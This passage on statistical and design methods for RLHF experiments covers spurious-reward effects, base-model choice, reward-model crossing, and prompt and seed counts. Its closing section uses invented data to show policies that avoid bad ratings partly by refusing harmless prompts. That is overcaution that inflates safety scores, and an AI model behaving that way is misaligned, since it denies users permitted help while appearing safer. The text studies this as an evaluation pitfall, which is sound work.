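A result from one model family may reflect that family's pretraining. In mathematics, some models improve even when the rewards contain no information. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers still dispute the cause, but one possible explanation is that Qwen's pretraining data included test problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found a similar contrast between Qwen3-8B and the other two families when models were rewarded for incorrect answers.

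Even two checkpoints of one model can respond differently to the same training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B on the same responses and the same random rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of pretraining and the other from 5 billion tokens later. With one set of responses, the later checkpoint gained 4.5 points and the earlier one gained 0.6. With another set, the gains were 13.7 and 2.9 points.

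These experiments concern mathematics, and preference training may behave differently. But running PPO once with random rewards on each base model would take little extra compute, and would check how much improvement occurs without any information about preferences.

The comparison should include both pretrained and aligned checkpoints. An aligned model has less room to improve, and its earlier training may have taught it another model's preferences. *Preference Leakage* used pretrained students for that reason. With pretrained models, however, part of the apparent gain may come from learning the answer format. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found large gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but only marginal ones for its instruction-tuned version under the same training. Running supervised fine-tuning before PPO and measuring the gain from that point removes most of this effect.

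For a small laboratory in 2026, Qwen3, OLMo 3 7B and the smaller Llama 3.2 models are practical choices. Qwen3 comes in many sizes, with both pretrained and aligned versions. OLMo 3 has public checkpoints from different stages of training, which helps separate the effects of pretraining and alignment. SmolLM2-1.7B could add a fourth family with little extra compute. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, are riskier. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning, warns that token-level probability ratios, which PPO also uses, can make these models collapse.

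The OPT and Llama 2 results may not carry over to these models. OPT-1.3B was a weak starting point for a reward model, and *RewardUQ* found that size and initialisation matter more than the choice of uncertainty method. The old policies also had more harmful responses to remove. By DPRM's own estimate, 3.9% of ratings for OPT-2.7B before PPO were "unhelpful and harmful", and PPO with the transport version of DPRM reduced this to 1.7%. For Llama-2-7B, the share fell from 0.5% to 0.15%. If these were human ratings, confirming the OPT improvement would take about 920 independent ratings per arm, and confirming the Llama improvement about 3,800. A current aligned model may produce even fewer harmful responses to ordinary prompts, so a test of harm reduction needs difficult prompts.

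### Crossing reward models and policies

A reward model's backbone is the base model that developers trained it from. Crossing means training scalar and distributional reward models from each backbone and using every reward model with every policy. The table uses invented post-PPO scores to show why this matters.

| Policy | Llama backbone, scalar | Llama backbone, distributional | Qwen backbone, scalar | Qwen backbone, distributional |
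|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 60 | 61 | 55 | 56 |
| Qwen | 56 | 57 | 62 | 63 |

The distributional model is 1 point better in every case. But a researcher who tested only the Llama policy, and compared a distributional model built on Llama with a scalar model built on Qwen, would find a 6-point advantage. If the backbones were swapped, the distributional model would appear 4 points worse.

If the distributional gain appeared only when the reward model and policy matched, the method would still be useful, but the claim would have to be narrower. Testing two arms with two backbones, two policies and three seeds takes 24 PPO runs.

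Model families use different tokenizers, which complicates PPO software when the policy and reward model come from different families. Malik and colleagues avoided this by using only reward models with the policy's tokenizer. A laboratory can do the same by pairing a policy from one lineage with a reward model from another in the same family, such as Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct. This tests the effect of mismatched lineages but provides less evidence about how results vary between families.

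### How many prompts?

If the true win rate is p, the number of prompts needed to distinguish it from 50% is about

n = ((1.96 · 0.5 + 0.84 · √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))².

With one independent judgment per prompt, an evaluation needs about 780 prompts to have an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level if the win rate is 55%, and about 4,900 if it is 52%. Small test sets can easily mislead. Verma describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when the sample grew from 36 to 500.

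Several judgments of the same responses, such as those of DPRM's seven simulated judges, add less information than the same number of judgments on new prompts. With m judgments per prompt and a correlation of ρ between them, n prompts are worth about

n · m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent judgments. If seven roles judge 500 prompts and their verdicts correlate at 0.5, the 3,500 verdicts are worth only 875. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which account for this. On one reading benchmark with many questions per passage, they were three times as large as the naive ones.

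Miller also recommends comparing two models question by question. For ratings, this removes variation caused by some prompts being harder than others. If the two models' scores have the same variance and correlate at 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. The Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates paired and clustered confidence intervals.

### How many seeds?

Evaluating on more prompts gives a better estimate of how good two particular policies are, but finding out whether the same method would win again requires new training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) varied the seed in supervised fine-tuning and found that variation between runs was about twice as large as the sampling variation.

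The standard deviation between seeds is often a few points. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), in which AI agents trained Qwen3-4B-Base, reports values mostly between 1 and 3 points and as high as 6.9. *MLToolBench* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about 1 point across three reinforcement learning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model.

With a standard deviation of s and k seeds per arm, the 95% interval for the difference between two arms is

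difference ± t · s · √(2/k),

where t comes from the t-distribution with 2k − 2 degrees of freedom. For s = 2 points, this gives:

| Seeds per arm | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 3 | ±4.5 points |
| 5 | ±2.9 points |
| 10 | ±1.9 points |

Three seeds can therefore establish only a large gain. An 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gain takes about 17 seeds per arm.

The intervals are wide partly because three runs give a poor estimate of s. If results vary across seeds by about the same amount on every base model, researchers can estimate s from all the runs together. With four base models, two arms and three seeds, this narrows the interval for each base model from ±4.5 to about ±3.5 points without extra training.

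### Combining base models

A sign test gives the probability that the same method would win on every base model by chance alone. With four base models, the two-sided probability is 2 · (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, so even a unanimous result isn't significant at the 5% level. With six, the probability is about 0.03. The test assumes that the base models are independent, so two sizes of Qwen3, which share much of their pretraining, should not count as two separate confirmations.

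A pooled estimate uses the size of each effect, which the sign test ignores. The table compares a risk-averse arm with the distributional-mean arm, using invented results for four base models from different families. Ratings run from 0 to 100, and each interval assumes three seeds per arm and a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Base model (invented data) | Change in average rating | 95% interval | Change in very bad ratings | Change in refusals of harmless prompts |
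|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | 0.5 to 9.5 | −2.0 points | +0.5 points |
| B | +3 | −1.5 to 7.5 | −1.5 points | +1.0 points |
| C | +1 | −3.5 to 5.5 | −1.5 points | +3.0 points |
| D | −1 | −5.5 to 3.5 | −1.0 points | +6.0 points |

The average change in rating is +2 points, but the results vary too much to safely assume that the true effect is the same for every base model. Under that assumption, each estimate's standard error of about 1.6 points would give the average a standard error of 0.8 and an interval of roughly 0.4 to 3.6, which would look like a clear success.

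The four estimates have a variance of 6.7. Variation between seeds accounts for 2.7 of this, which leaves 4.0 for real differences between base models, a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error of the average, including these differences, is √(6.7/4), or about 1.3. With only four base models, the 95% interval for the average is 2 ± 4.1, or −2.1 to 6.1. The plausible range for a new base model is wider, from about −6 to 10.

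A fair report of this experiment would give all four effects and the pooled effect: "The risk-averse reward changed the average rating by +2.0 points (95% interval −2.1 to 6.1), and the true effect varied between base models with an estimated standard deviation of 2 points." It would also state that very bad ratings became rarer on all four models, while refusals of harmless prompts rose most on C and D, the two models that gained least. This suggests that the policies based on C and D avoided bad ratings partly by refusing to answer. A researcher who had tested only model A would have reported a 5-point gain with almost no extra refusals.
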